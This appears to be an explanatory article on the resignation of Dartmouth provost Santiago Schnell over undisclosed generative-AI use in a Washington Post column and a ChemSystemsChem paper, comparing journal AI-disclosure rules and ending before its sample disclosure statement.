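# The AI-disclosure rules that Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell was found to have breached

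## The two texts, the review and the resignation

Santiago Schnell, a mathematical biologist, was provost of Dartmouth College, a private university in Hanover, New Hampshire, from July 2025 until October 2026. He resigned after a five-member committee found that he had used generative AI in work he published under his own name without telling the publishers. Generative AI is software such as ChatGPT or Claude that produces text, code or images on request. The committee set out its findings in an eight-page memorandum, Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026).

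The findings concern two texts, a guest opinion column in The Washington Post and a research article in the chemistry journal ChemSystemsChem. The committee found that Schnell had broken both publications' rules about AI. The question was what an author should tell a publisher, and through the publisher the readers, about how he wrote a text. The committee was not asked to judge whether the chemistry was right or the column persuasive.

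### Schnell and the provost's office

A provost is the senior academic officer of an American university, usually second only to the president. *Mathematical biologist Santiago Schnell to serve as next provost* (2025), a report in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, describes the post at Dartmouth as "chief academic and budget officer", with charge of the graduate schools. Dartmouth College's web page *Office of the Provost* adds the curriculum, institutional policies and accreditation, and gives the office responsibility for Dartmouth's "overall academic excellence and integrity". The responsibility for integrity is probably much of the reason why the president became involved over a missing notice in a chemistry journal.

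Schnell was born in Venezuela and held posts at Indiana University, the University of Michigan and the University of Notre Dame, where he was dean of the College of Science when Dartmouth hired him. Dartmouth College's *Dartmouth Names Santiago Schnell as Provost* (2025) introduced him as a student of "the molecular continuum between health and disease". He started on 1 July 2025, also held a professorship in mathematics, and kept publishing. The committee counted at least 30 writings since his arrival, roughly two a month, and his CV listed seven more as forthcoming.

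He was also one of the people who spoke for AI at Dartmouth, which calls itself the birthplace of the field because scientists met there in the summer of 1956 for the research project that launched it. Schnell worked with a faculty committee on AI and had a special adviser on the subject. In a letter to colleagues, *Meet the Faculty Leadership Group on AI*, Schnell (2025) promised to make sure the work represented all of their perspectives. When Dartmouth partnered with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, he explained the background to the student newspaper. His office had surveyed the faculty in May 2025, and about 60% of respondents thought it important that students learn to use generative AI effectively within five years.

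Some of the faculty were unhappy with how this went. In the same report, The Dartmouth's *College announces AI partnership with Anthropic* (2026), the art historian Mary Coffey said members of the faculty group had told her that the college brought them the announcement only after making the decision. Her account suggests that AI was causing tension between professors and administrators well before anyone checked the provost's writing with an AI detector.

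### What the column and the article are about

The Post published Schnell's column on 9 August 2026 under the headline "Universities are fighting AI cheating. But there's a deeper problem." He wanted degrees to show separately how well a student works alone and with AI. If, for example, two students get the same grade for equally good essays, but one wrote hers alone and the other had ChatGPT draft most of his, an employer cannot tell from their degrees who worked alone. Catching cheats does not help much when the course allows AI, because neither student has cheated.

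Within three weeks, journalists applied that distinction to a newspaper column and asked what its author could do independently.

The research article, "Reaction Acceleration: Reviving the second derivative in chemical kinetics", is more technical. ChemSystemsChem published it on 16 September 2026. Chemical kinetics is the study of how fast reactions go. Its basic quantity is the rate, which is the first derivative d*c*/d*t*, where *c* is the concentration of a product at time *t*. The second derivative, d²*c*/d*t*², measures how quickly the rate is changing, much as acceleration does for the speed of a car. In a reaction that starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows as it runs short of starting material, the second derivative is positive while the rate rises, zero at its peak and negative as it falls. The word "Reviving" in the title signals an argument for bringing this quantity back into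 use.

Schnell used AI on the article's prose, computer code and figures. He was the sole author of both texts, so no co-author could have disclosed the AI use for him or shared the blame for the omission.

### From Semafor's report to the resignation

On 26 August 2026 the news outlet Semafor published an investigation of guest columns in major newspapers. It had run the columns through Pangram, a program that estimates whether generative AI wrote a text. *Dartmouth Provost's 'AI Dependency' Sparks Backlash* (Palmer, 2026), an article in the trade publication Inside Higher Ed, reports that Pangram rated ten guest essays from the Post, The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times as at least 80 percent AI-generated, and Schnell's as 100 percent. Schnell told Semafor that the essay came from his own thinking and that he had then used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and check the grammar.

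"Reaction Acceleration" appeared three weeks after that, with no word about AI in it.

On 21 September, the student newspaper The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as 'AI-written'* (2026) extended the test to his other work of that year and found a median of 96% "AI-written" text. ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that his writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was classified as human-written.

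Schnell told the student reporters that he used AI for "language refinement, copyediting, improving clarity and organization" and to write more efficiently. Most of this is language editing, meaning changes to grammar, wording and clarity that aim to leave the content as it was. Much of the later argument depends on that category. "Organization" is a borderline case, since moving the parts of an argument around can change the argument. His phrase to Semafor, "refine a few arguments", seems to describe more than language editing. The reporters then ran his reply through a detector, which labelled it AI-written too. Schnell answered that he had "developed the substance and wrote a draft" before using an AI tool for language and clarity.

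On 22 September Schnell wrote to Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, about the chemistry article and conceded that "a disclosure would have been the best approach". On 25 September Beilock convened the committee and asked for its answers by 21 October. By 29 September, Palmer reported, some students and professors were demanding that Dartmouth fire Schnell. They objected less to his use of AI than to his seeming to follow a different rule from students, who have to acknowledge generative AI in their coursework. Using AI was common among people in his position. In Inside Higher Ed's 2026 survey of chief academic officers, 65 percent said they used it to draft messages to faculty, staff or students.

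On 6 October, nearly three weeks after publication, Schnell wrote to ChemSystemsChem and reported some of his AI use.

The committee delivered its report on Tuesday 27 October. The next day, in Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), Beilock announced that Schnell was resigning as provost and leaving the university. She wrote that "this was his decision". Matthew Delmont, a historian, became interim provost, with a term through June 2028. A conference for the field's seventieth anniversary, "What Must Remain Human?", opened at Dartmouth on 29 October.

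It is hard to judge from outside how freely Schnell chose to resign. The committee had recommended no penalty, but Palmer (2026) noted in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* that faculty leaders were due to hold a vote of no confidence in him less than two weeks after his resignation. Such a vote is a formal declaration that the faculty no longer trusts an administrator. It does not usually remove anyone by itself, though few provosts would want to stay after losing one. Schnell referred the Associated Press to his lawyers, who did not immediately comment.

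### The committee, its questions and its answers

David Kotz, a computer scientist, chaired the committee. He had been provost himself until Schnell succeeded him. The other members were:

- Hany Farid, also a professor of computer science at Dartmouth;
- Odette Harris, a professor of spinal cord injury medicine at Stanford University and a Dartmouth trustee;
- Peter Orner, who directs Dartmouth's creative writing programme;
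- Lindsay Whaley, a professor of classics and linguistics who chairs the linguistics department.

Beilock called the committee independent. All five had ties to Dartmouth, however, and none came to the work as an editor at either publication.

Her four-part charge covered what Schnell had published since July 2025. She asked the committee to measure his conduct "against the criteria of the publications to which he submitted his work". For the first question, at least, the committee could therefore compare what he had done with each publisher's rule as it stood. It did not have to decide how much AI use is too much in general.

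| The president's question | The committee's answer |
|---|---|
| Did Schnell meet the publications' requirements on AI use and disclosure? | No, in at least two instances: the ChemSystemsChem article and the Post column |
| How did he use AI in his academic and published writings? | To "materially alter his published work" |
| Was he honest about his AI use? | He "was not forthcoming" |
| Would his AI use violate Dartmouth policy? | He "fell short" of the standards in Dartmouth's ethics code, its honor principle and its medical school's policy on professionalism |

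The report's summary describes two breaches, one of "at least one publication's" requirement and one of a national newspaper's stated policy. The publication is ChemSystemsChem, which required Schnell to disclose the kind of AI use that the committee found. The newspaper is the Post, which had its own policy for guest writers. Because the rules differ, evidence that Schnell breached one does not settle whether he breached the other.

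Two is also the minimum number of breaches. The committee had about a month and looked closely only at texts that met four conditions: Schnell was sole or lead author; the publisher had a rule at the time of submission that barred AI or required disclosure; his own messages or the logs of his Dartmouth Claude account indicated that he had used AI to edit the work; and the published text had an incomplete disclosure or none. These conditions select the cases that are easiest to prove, so the result is not a rate of two breaches in thirty, and it does not establish whether the rest of his output complied with the rules.

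The committee compared Schnell's conduct with the standards in Dartmouth's own policies, but it did not use Dartmouth's procedures for hearing complaints under them. Its finding that he "fell short" is the considered opinion of five colleagues and carries less weight than a disciplinary verdict.

### Rules that rely on the author's word

Authors usually tell a publisher about their use of AI in a disclosure statement, a written notice to the publisher or its readers of which AI tool they used and for what. A rule that requires a statement also needs a disclosure threshold, the kind or amount of AI use above which an author must disclose it. Authors compare their own use with the threshold to decide whether to write a statement.

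Editors and peer reviewers, the outside experts who check a research article before a journal accepts it, see the finished text but not the chat log, the stored record of a user's requests to an AI tool and the tool's replies. A paragraph that Claude has reworked may look just like one that its author reworked. Journals depend on the author's word in other matters too, such as who paid for the research, but a grant usually leaves a record with the funder, where a suspicious editor can look for it. Chat logs tend to sit in the author's own account. The committee could read some of Schnell's because Dartmouth ran the account. He did not hand over the logs of his personal accounts when the committee asked for them, and it had no other way to get them.

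So the author holds nearly all of the evidence and is also the first to judge it. This is a problem even with honest authors, because people judge their own work leniently, and someone who thinks of their ChatGPT use as polishing won't think to report it. Schnell told Beilock that his use of AI on the chemistry article was below the journal's threshold for disclosure. The committee, which had the Claude logs, concluded that it was well above. Which of them was right depends on what the journal had asked its authors to report.

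## What the journal requires authors to disclose

Wiley publishes ChemSystemsChem. Bhavsar, Duffy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policies on artificial intelligence chatbots among academic publishers* that publishers, more than individual journals, set the rules on AI. As of 2026, Wiley requires authors who have used AI to "substantially edit, develop, or translate any part of a manuscript" to describe that use in the manuscript. Authors who have used AI only for spelling, grammar and "general editing" do not have to disclose it.

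That wording comes from *Wiley AI Guidelines*, a summary, with quotations, published by Enago, a company that sells editing services to researchers. Enago updated the summary on 30 March 2026, less than six months before ChemSystemsChem published Schnell's article. When he paraphrased the rule to Dartmouth's president that September, he named the same three activities, so Wiley had probably not changed the threshold for disclosure in between. According to the committee's report for Dartmouth College, the duty to disclose applied when he submitted the article and when the journal accepted and published it.

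### Which uses cross the threshold

A chemist who writes a paper in Spanish and has ChatGPT translate it into English must disclose that, even if she wrote every sentence of the original. "Develop" includes drafting, so an author whose abstract began as a ChatGPT draft must disclose that too.

"Substantially edit" is harder to interpret. The rules exempt general editing but not substantial editing, and they give no measure for either. If an author asks Claude to correct his grammar and it changes "the rates was measured" to "the rates were measured", he has nothing to disclose. If he asks it to make the introduction more persuasive, and it moves the third paragraph to the front and drops a qualification, that is a substantial edit on any sensible reading.

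Many requests probably fall between these, such as asking a tool to "make this clearer" for a whole manuscript. The tool may change nearly every sentence while seeming to keep every claim the same. Each change alone is general editing, but together they replace most of the author's prose, and honest people could disagree about whether that is substantial.

The word "solely" makes the rule clear in some mixed cases. For example, an author who uses ChatGPT to check spelling and also to write the conclusion cannot rely on the exemption.

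Like Wiley, other publishers leave this boundary vague. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, complains that the criteria are unclear at many journals, which require disclosure when AI is used to revise or edit a text but not when it is used for grammar checks, spelling checks "and similar tasks". Researchers can damage their reputations by disclosing AI use in the wrong way, according to *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a study of what journal editors in health professions education expect.

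### What the statement contains and when it is due

Wiley asks authors to document all the AI they use, including what each tool was for, whether it "influenced key arguments or conclusions", and how they checked its output. This record covers more than the published description, which is compulsory only above the threshold. A disclosure usually takes two or three sentences. For example, an author who had Claude rewrite her discussion section would need to name Claude and say that it rewrote the section. She should also say whether the rewriting changed any conclusion and how she verified the result.

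The description goes in the methods section, the acknowledgements or a separate disclosure statement, all of which readers can see in the article. A private message to the editor would not meet a requirement to put the description in the manuscript.

The wording that Enago quotes sets no separate deadline for describing AI use. Because the description is part of the manuscript, it is due at submission. If the author first uses AI during revision, the description belongs in the revised version. Other publishers may have different rules. The STM Association is a trade body whose members publish about two-thirds of all scientific journal articles. Its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) leaves each publisher to consider whether it needs a declaration at submission, in the published article or both.

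### Figures, code and replies to reviewers

Wiley is stricter about figures than about prose. It bars authors from using AI to "create, alter, or manipulate original research data or results", including data visualisations, illustrations and photographs, even if they disclose it.

The ban's scope is less clear. Enago takes it to cover drawings that only illustrate an idea. Wiley's October 2025 announcement, as it appears in UKSG's *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use*, prohibits AI-edited photographs in journals but allows conceptual illustrations, which it distinguishes from images that serve as evidence. Wiley's account of its own policy should count for more than an outside company's reading of it. But the ban does include the word "illustrations", so an author who wants an AI-drawn diagram would be safer asking the editor first.

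Graphs are the most important figures in a paper on chemical kinetics. Suppose an author has measured some concentrations and asks Claude for a short program that plots them against time. Taken literally, the ban covers the resulting graph, because it is a data visualisation that AI helped to create. But the ban is presumably meant to keep invented or doctored results out of journals, and a graph that plots real measurements accurately does not undermine that purpose. The wording does not make clear whether such a graph is allowed. It also does not distinguish between using AI to generate a graph and using it to move the legend.

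The rule does not mention computer code. Enago sorts Wiley's requirements by nine kinds of use and lists refining code as "not defined". The phrase "any part of a manuscript" could cover code printed in the article or its supplementary files, but it is harder to apply to a program in an online repository that the article only links to. The omission is odd because a mistake in the code can change the result of a computational paper, which polishing a sentence rarely does.

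The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME), which advises journals, is much more specific. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* (Chigwada and Ngulube, 2026) reports that WAME recommends authors who have AI write code state this in both the abstract and the methods section. Authors who use a prompt to generate results should give it in full, with the date and time, the tool and its version. These recommendations come from medical editors and do not bind an author who submits to a chemistry journal.

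In a reply to reviewers, an author answers the referees' criticisms and lists the resulting changes. This letter goes to the editor and is not part of the manuscript, so none of the wording Enago quotes applies to it. Under this rule, an author may have ChatGPT write the whole letter without disclosing it. But if AI rewrites a section of the manuscript because a reviewer objected to it, the usual disclosure threshold applies to that section.

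Wiley gives reviewers less freedom than authors, who can use AI to write their response letters without disclosing it. Reviewers may use AI to improve their comments only if they report it when they submit them, according to *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*, a July 2026 paper, and they must not upload the unpublished manuscript to an AI model. Springer Nature's Nature Portfolio journals also ask reviewers to declare any AI that supported their evaluation, according to the Usher Institute's *Here’s what the publishers exactly said about AI use*.

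Authors can also ask an AI tool to review a manuscript before they submit it. The disclosure rule is hard to apply to this use, because criticism doesn't change the manuscript unless the author acts on it. Wiley wants a record of whether a tool influenced the key arguments or conclusions, so advice that led an author to change a conclusion probably belongs in the statement, while advice the author ignored probably does not.

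### How the rule changed between 2023 and 2026

The committee found that Wiley had required disclosure since at least 2023, and two studies of publishers' websites support this finding. Schnell believed that the requirement had begun only in 2025.

For *Publishers’ and journals’ instructions to authors on use of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Ganjavi, Eppler and colleagues screened publishers' and journals' sites on 19 and 20 May 2023 and later updated their search. Its data supplement, *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces Wiley's guidelines. Bhavsar and colleagues checked 162 publishers between September and December 2023 and found that only 56, including Wiley, had a public policy on authors' use of AI chatbots. Of those, 49 required disclosure and four banned chatbots completely.

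In the 2023 version, an author who had used a tool such as ChatGPT "to develop any portion of a manuscript" had to describe this "transparently and in detail" in the methods section or the acknowledgements. The rule did not apply to tools for improving "spelling, grammar, and general editing". The journal's editor, or whoever was responsible for its editorial policy, made the final decision on whether a particular use was acceptable.

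Most of the later changes made the rules less ambiguous. In 2023 "develop" was the only verb that triggered the duty to disclose, so an author who had used AI to edit a paper heavily could argue that any amount of editing was exempt. The later wording requires disclosure of substantial editing and exempts only AI used solely for lighter work. It also adds translation, and a separate disclosure statement as a third place to describe AI use. The ban on AI-made data and images is also new. The 2023 supplement records detailed restrictions on images at Elsevier, a rival publisher, and none at Wiley.

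These changes are difficult to date exactly. Wiley announced new guidance twice in 2025. NISO's *Wiley Releases AI Guidelines for Authors* (2025) reports the first release, at the London Book Fair in March. Those guidelines suggested ways to use AI while keeping the author's own voice, checking accuracy and protecting privacy. Research Information's *Wiley guidelines “give researchers clear path forward” in AI use*, which reports the second release, makes clear that the first guidelines were for book authors.

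Wiley announced the second set of guidelines, for journal authors, editors and peer reviewers, on 29 October 2025. It had interviewed more than 40 authors and editors and drawn on a survey in which 73% of respondents wanted guidance from publishers. These guidelines covered both disclosure and images, so they are the most likely source of the stricter wording, but Wiley could have changed the text at any point between the 2023 studies and Enago's update in March 2026.

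Individual journals' rules may also lag behind their publisher's. In mid-2026, the commercial website Manusights had a guide to Angewandte Chemie, another Wiley chemistry journal, that still described the journal's notice to authors in its 2023 wording, with the broad exemption for general editing. A vendor's guide is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, an author could find an older rule on a journal's page than on Wiley's. The older rule would help only an author who had used AI solely for editing, because the 2023 wording also required disclosure when AI was used to develop part of a paper.

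### Why an AI tool cannot be listed as an author

After ChatGPT appeared, some researchers named the AI tool they had used as a co-author. *Academic publisher guidelines on AI usage* (Perkins and Roe, 2024) cites a paper with ChatGPT as its second author. Publishers quickly stopped this, and none of the 56 policies that Bhavsar and colleagues found allowed an AI tool to be an author.

Wiley said in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be listed as an author because it cannot initiate original research without human direction, cannot be accountable for the published work, and has no legal standing or ability to hold or assign copyright.

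Accountability is the strongest of these arguments, because a journal needs someone who can answer for a published result that turns out to be wrong, however capable chatbots become. The claim about initiating research described the software of 2023 and becomes less convincing as the software improves. The copyright argument depends partly on the country, since Perkins and Roe report that Chinese law, unlike American law, does not require an author to be a person.

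The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group whose definition of authorship many journals outside medicine also use, builds this into its criteria. An author must meet all four:

1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content;
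3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Perkins and Roe accept that a language model can contribute substantially to a paper and help revise it, but it does not qualify as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. An AI tool may therefore do much of an author's work without receiving authorship credit, and readers learn what it contributed from the disclosure statement.

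### The common standards behind the rule

Most of Wiley's requirements originated elsewhere. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers in all fields, announced its position on AI on 13 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) followed in May, according to *Editorial policies of Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*. All three barred AI from authorship and required authors to disclose its use.

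Wiley's 2023 text cites COPE for the ban on AI authors. Its instruction to describe AI use in the methods section probably also comes from COPE. COPE recommends that authors state there which tool they used and how, whether to write the manuscript, make images or graphs, or collect and analyse data. COPE's list of uses is longer than Wiley's. An author who followed COPE would have to disclose AI help with graphs and data analysis, which would include much of the code in a computational paper.

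The ICMJE's influence is less direct, because its recommendations are for medical journals. In its 2023 text, Wiley calls accountability "a generally held requirement of authorship", which matches the ICMJE's fourth criterion. The ICMJE wants authors to report help with writing, including help from AI, in the acknowledgements, because writing assistance and language editing do not make anyone an author. It has since moved from general advice to saying what authors should disclose and where, and it updated its recommendations in April 2025.

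The exemption for grammar and general editing does not seem to come from either body. In the same comparison of standards, the row on using AI to improve language is blank for COPE, the ICMJE and WAME. The nearest match is a set of STM Association guidelines, which Chigwada and Ngulube quote. They let authors use AI to refine, correct, format and edit their texts, but require them to disclose any use that goes further. They also forbid authors to use AI to "create, alter, or manipulate original research data and results", which differs from Wiley's wording by one word.

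The exemption in Wiley's rule leaves more to the author's judgement than any other part of it. A publishers' trade association has a similar exemption, but the ethics bodies do not. Publishers have a practical reason for it. If authors had to report every grammar check, nearly every article would carry a notice, and readers would learn little from any of them.

### How Elsevier and Springer Nature draw the line

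Despite the common standards, publishers set different thresholds for disclosure. The table compares the two versions of Wiley's rules with the 2023 rules of three other publishers. Wiley's 2026 rules come from Enago, and the rest come from the supplement by Ganjavi and colleagues.

| Publisher | What an author must disclose | What is exempt | Where the disclosure goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley, 2023 | Using AI to develop any portion of the manuscript | Tools for spelling, grammar and general editing | Methods or acknowledgements |
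| Wiley, 2026 | Using AI to substantially edit, develop or translate any part | AI used solely for spelling, grammar and general editing | Methods, acknowledgements or a separate disclosure |
| Elsevier, 2023 | Any generative AI in the writing process | Basic tools for checking grammar, spelling and references | A separate section before the references |
| Springer, 2023 | Any use of a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT | None stated | Methods or another suitable part |
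| Oxford University Press, 2023 | Any use of AI, with writing code as one example | None stated | Cover letter, and methods or acknowledgements |

In 2023 Elsevier allowed authors to use generative AI in the writing process only to improve readability and language, and it required them to disclose that use. They had to disclose using ChatGPT even to smooth a few sentences, but not using an ordinary spelling checker. Elsevier's rule depended on which tool an author used, whereas Wiley's depends on how much the tool changed. Elsevier's test is easier to apply honestly, because an author always knows whether he opened ChatGPT, but it also requires disclosure of a great deal of harmless use.

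Elsevier also supplied a model statement in which the author names the tool, gives the reason for using it, and confirms that they reviewed and edited the output and take full responsibility for the content. Elsevier's current page, *Generative AI policies for journals*, still requires a disclosure statement at submission. Chigwada and Ngulube describe the requirement as covering any use of generative AI or AI-assisted tools.

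Springer Nature at first required authors to document any use of a large language model. It later exempted AI-assisted copy editing of human-written text, which brought its policy closer to Wiley's. Chigwada and Ngulube report that it prohibits the publication of images made by generative AI.

The Royal Society of Chemistry has a stricter rule in its *Author responsibilities*, which require authors to describe any use of AI in producing any part of a manuscript. A chemist who uses ChatGPT to smooth the prose of a finished paper must report it when submitting to one of the Society's journals. If she submits the same paper to ChemSystemsChem instead, she first has to decide whether the smoothing was substantial enough to report.

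## How the chemistry article fell short of the journal's rule

The committee found that Schnell used Claude to "substantially edit" the manuscript of "Reaction Acceleration", troubleshoot errors in its computer code and generate figures. He did not tell the journal about this when he submitted the article or when it appeared. Wiley's 2026 rule also uses the phrase "substantially edit", so if the committee was right about the editing, Schnell breached the rule.

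Dartmouth College's report quotes five examples of the prompts that Schnell typed to Claude. They come from the logs of his Dartmouth account, and the committee did not use an AI detector, as Palmer noted. The report does not reproduce Claude's replies or compare the article before and after them, so readers have to rely on the committee's account of how much of the article changed.

According to the committee, Schnell sent these prompts while dealing with the peer reviewers' comments, after the journal had asked for major revisions. Editors ask for major revisions when they think a paper may be publishable but needs serious changes, and they usually send the new version back to the reviewers. In two of the prompts Schnell mentions submitting the paper, so he may have sent those before the journal had seen it, or he may have meant submitting the revised version.

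### The five requests

| What Schnell asked Claude for | Does the disclosure rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| A referee report, as if from an expert in "nonlinear chemical dynamics and mathematical chemical kinetics" | Open: it depends on what he changed as a result |
| "Please make the corrections to the files, and the repo" | Plainly, for the manuscript files; arguably, for the code |
| Changes to the legend and a label in figure 5 | Arguably, and a separate ban may apply |
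| A check for any "scientific issue" that would prevent him from submitting | Open: it depends on what he changed as a result |
| A comparison of Claude's reply to the reviewers with one that ChatGPT had written | No: the reply is not part of the manuscript |

Schnell's request for corrections matters most. He gave Claude the paper's "tex files", the source files for LaTeX, a typesetting system that mathematicians and many physical scientists use. Changing those files changes the manuscript itself. He asked Claude to make the corrections, send him any new figures it had to generate, and tell him what it had changed "so that I can take a look into it". He would not have needed to ask what had changed if he had dictated every correction, so Claude was apparently deciding, at least in part, how to rewrite the text.

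Claude's editing was probably too extensive to fall under the exemption. The committee, which had the logs, called it substantial, and editors don't usually ask for major revisions over small problems. Schnell could reasonably call the work general editing if Claude fixed only small things the reviewers had raised, such as a missing reference, a symbol with two definitions and a few sentences that didn't parse. Without the two versions of the text, some doubt remains about how much Claude rewrote.

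The same request covered "the repo", the repository that holds the paper's program files. Wiley's rule does not mention code. In his prompt for a referee report, Schnell listed the paper, its supplementary materials and the repository separately, which somewhat supports the view that the code was not part of the manuscript.

But the numbers and graphs in a computational paper come from its code. Suppose that a program estimates the second derivative from three concentrations, 1.00, 1.10 and 1.24, taken 0.1 seconds apart. The usual formula adds the outer two values, subtracts twice the middle one, and divides by the square of the time step:

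(1.24 − 2 × 1.10 + 1.00) / 0.1² = 4

If the programmer forgets to square the time step, the answer is 0.4, and every curve that depends on it is ten times too low. An AI tool that corrects this mistake changes the paper's results without altering its prose.

The errors in Schnell's code may only have stopped the program from running, as many bugs do. If a fix changed a number or a graph in the article, Claude had helped to develop part of the manuscript, and Schnell should have disclosed that. The rule is unclear about whether he had to disclose fixes that left the article unchanged.

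For figure 5, Schnell wanted to remove the legend at the top because the caption already described it. He also pointed out that the label "nominal 95%" was on the blue line in one panel. Statisticians use "nominal 95%" to mean that a range of estimates is supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time, so the figure probably plots computed results rather than illustrating an idea. That would make it a data visualisation, which Wiley bars authors from altering with AI even if they disclose its use.

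This request may therefore have broken the literal wording of a stricter rule than the one the committee applied. But the changes were cosmetic. If a Python script draws the figure, Claude needed only to delete the legend command and change the label's coordinates, which would not have moved the blue line. An editor probably wouldn't treat that as tampering with results.

The committee's broader finding that Claude generated figures is more serious, because making a new figure may involve choosing which results to show and on what scale. The committee did not identify those figures or explain how Claude made them. It counted them among the uses that Schnell should have disclosed, but did not accuse him of breaking the ban on AI-made images.

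Two of the prompts asked Claude only for criticism, which authors often ask of colleagues too. Wiley's disclosure rules cover more than help with prose. infoDOCKET's *New Wiley Guidelines Give Researchers Clear Path Forward in Responsible AI Use* (2025) reproduces the publisher's October 2025 announcement, which describes standards "covering drafting and editing, study design" and more. Enago adds that authors must disclose AI help with finding references. Whether Schnell had to disclose these two requests depends on whether he acted on the advice. In another prompt he wrote that he had "made the corrections to the introduction", apparently by himself, but it is unclear whether he was following Claude's suggestions.

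The journal's rule does not cover the reply to the reviewers, but Schnell's prompt about it shows that he knowingly had both ChatGPT and Claude draft it. He told Claude that he had asked ChatGPT for a version of the response, then asked whether Claude would change anything in "your version".

### Schnell's defence of 22 September

On 21 September The Dartmouth published Schnell's statement that AI was not a "substitute" for his "intellectual judgment or authorship". Even if that is true, an author who supplies every idea in a paper may still have to disclose that Claude substantially edited it.

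In his email to Beilock the next day, Schnell said that he had relied on "author instructions" from before 2025, which the publisher had since updated to request AI disclosures, and that he had revised the article "without checking the new instructions to the authors". He added that the new instructions required disclosure only for developing a paper with AI, substantive edits and translation. "This wasn't the case," he wrote, although he conceded that it would have been best to disclose.

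These arguments don't fit together well. If he had not checked the new instructions when he revised the article, he could not have relied on their threshold when he left out a disclosure. His judgement that he had stayed below it came later, after the student newspaper had reported on his writing.

The committee rejected his account of when the requirement began, and documents from 2024 and 2025 support its earlier date of 2023. Mayer (2024), the editor of a Wiley journal, included the rule on AI tools used "to develop any portion" of a manuscript in slides for a September 2024 talk on publishing ethics. Wiley's April 2025 guidelines, copied on the website of the medical magazine The Hospitalist, contain almost the same sentence and require disclosure on submission. An author who followed the pre-2025 instructions would therefore still have had to disclose AI use.

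More charitably, Schnell may have been thinking of much older instructions. Experienced authors often know a journal's requirements from earlier papers and don't reread them, and instructions from before 2023 probably didn't mention AI. A journal's own page can also be updated later than its publisher's. Either could explain his mistake about the date.

Neither would excuse it, because authors are responsible for checking the current instructions. Schnell also had particular reason to check them after 26 August, when Semafor reported on his use of AI in the Post column. ChemSystemsChem did not publish the chemistry article until three weeks later. Journals can usually add a sentence shortly before publication, so he probably still had time to ask for one.

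His claim about the threshold is the more important part of the defence because it would clear him even if he was wrong about the date. None of the five prompts involves translation, but they are evidence against him on the other two criteria, developing the paper and editing it substantively. He asked Claude to correct the manuscript files after the journal had requested major revisions. The committee also found that Claude generated figures, which is hard to describe as editing.

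His paraphrase also changes the rule slightly. Wiley's wording is "substantially edit", while Schnell wrote of "substantive edits". "Substantially" refers to how much of the text changes, but "substantive" can mean a change to the content. If Claude rewords every sentence of a paper but leaves every claim intact, the edits are substantial but perhaps not substantive. An author thinking of "substantive" edits could sincerely believe that he has nothing to report. But he must still follow Wiley's wording, and corrections that answer reviewers' criticisms of a scientific paper are often substantive too.

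### The missing dates

The committee's report gives the article's publication date but not its submission or acceptance dates. Those two dates would show which version of Wiley's rule applied at each stage.

The April 2025 copy still has the looser 2023 wording, which is consistent with the stricter version appearing in late October 2025. If Schnell had finished his revisions by then, he could argue that even heavy editing of the prose was exempt, but he could not easily argue that the figures were.

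This argument is unlikely to help him, because ChemSystemsChem published the article more than ten months after the October guidelines. Journals usually put a paper online within weeks of accepting it, so the acceptance almost certainly came after the change, and the major revisions probably did too. The committee found that the policies in force at submission, acceptance and publication all required disclosure of "AI use of this kind". If that is right, the missing dates don't affect whether Schnell broke the rule, only how easily he could have misread it.

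### The email of 6 October and the journal's response

Schnell wrote to the journal on 6 October, eleven days after Beilock convened the committee. He said that he had used ChatGPT for three kinds of work:

- refining the language and improving the exposition, meaning how clearly the paper explains its subject;
- reviewing the Python code and the documentation that helps other researchers reproduce the results;
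- checking that the manuscript, the supporting information and the figures were consistent with one another.

He did not mention Claude.

The email may be accurate in what it says, because Schnell could have used ChatGPT for all of these things through a personal account whose logs the committee did not have. In that case, AI did more work on the article than the Claude logs show, because the ChatGPT work would be in addition to Claude's editing, troubleshooting and figures.

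Schnell left out Claude, which would be a serious omission even if he had described ChatGPT's work perfectly. Wiley wants authors to document all the AI they use, and the committee's evidence suggests that Claude had a large part in the revision. Schnell may have forgotten, or thought Claude's part was minor, but he almost certainly knew he was using more than one tool, because he had compared their drafts of the same letter.

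The wording of Schnell's email also suggests a smaller role for AI than the logs show. He told the journal that ChatGPT had reviewed the code and checked the figures, but he had told Claude to "make the corrections" and to supply new figures if needed. An editor who had only the email would probably think that the AI had found problems and Schnell had fixed them himself.

The email is also hard to reconcile with what he told Beilock two weeks earlier. Improving a paper's exposition can go well beyond correcting grammar and spelling, and he now thought it worth reporting. He may not have been admitting that he had crossed the threshold, since an author can disclose more than a rule requires, and he had already said that disclosure would have been the best approach.

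The email did not add the information to the article itself, which ChemSystemsChem would have to amend by publishing a correction. No correction or statement from the journal was publicly known as of early December 2026, and the committee's report does not mention any reply to Schnell's email. The journal may be examining the article privately, as editors often say little until they reach a decision.

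### A disclosure that would have met the rule

Schnell could have met the requirement with one paragraph in the acknowledgements. Using only what appears in the committee's findings, his prompts and his email to the journal, it might have read:

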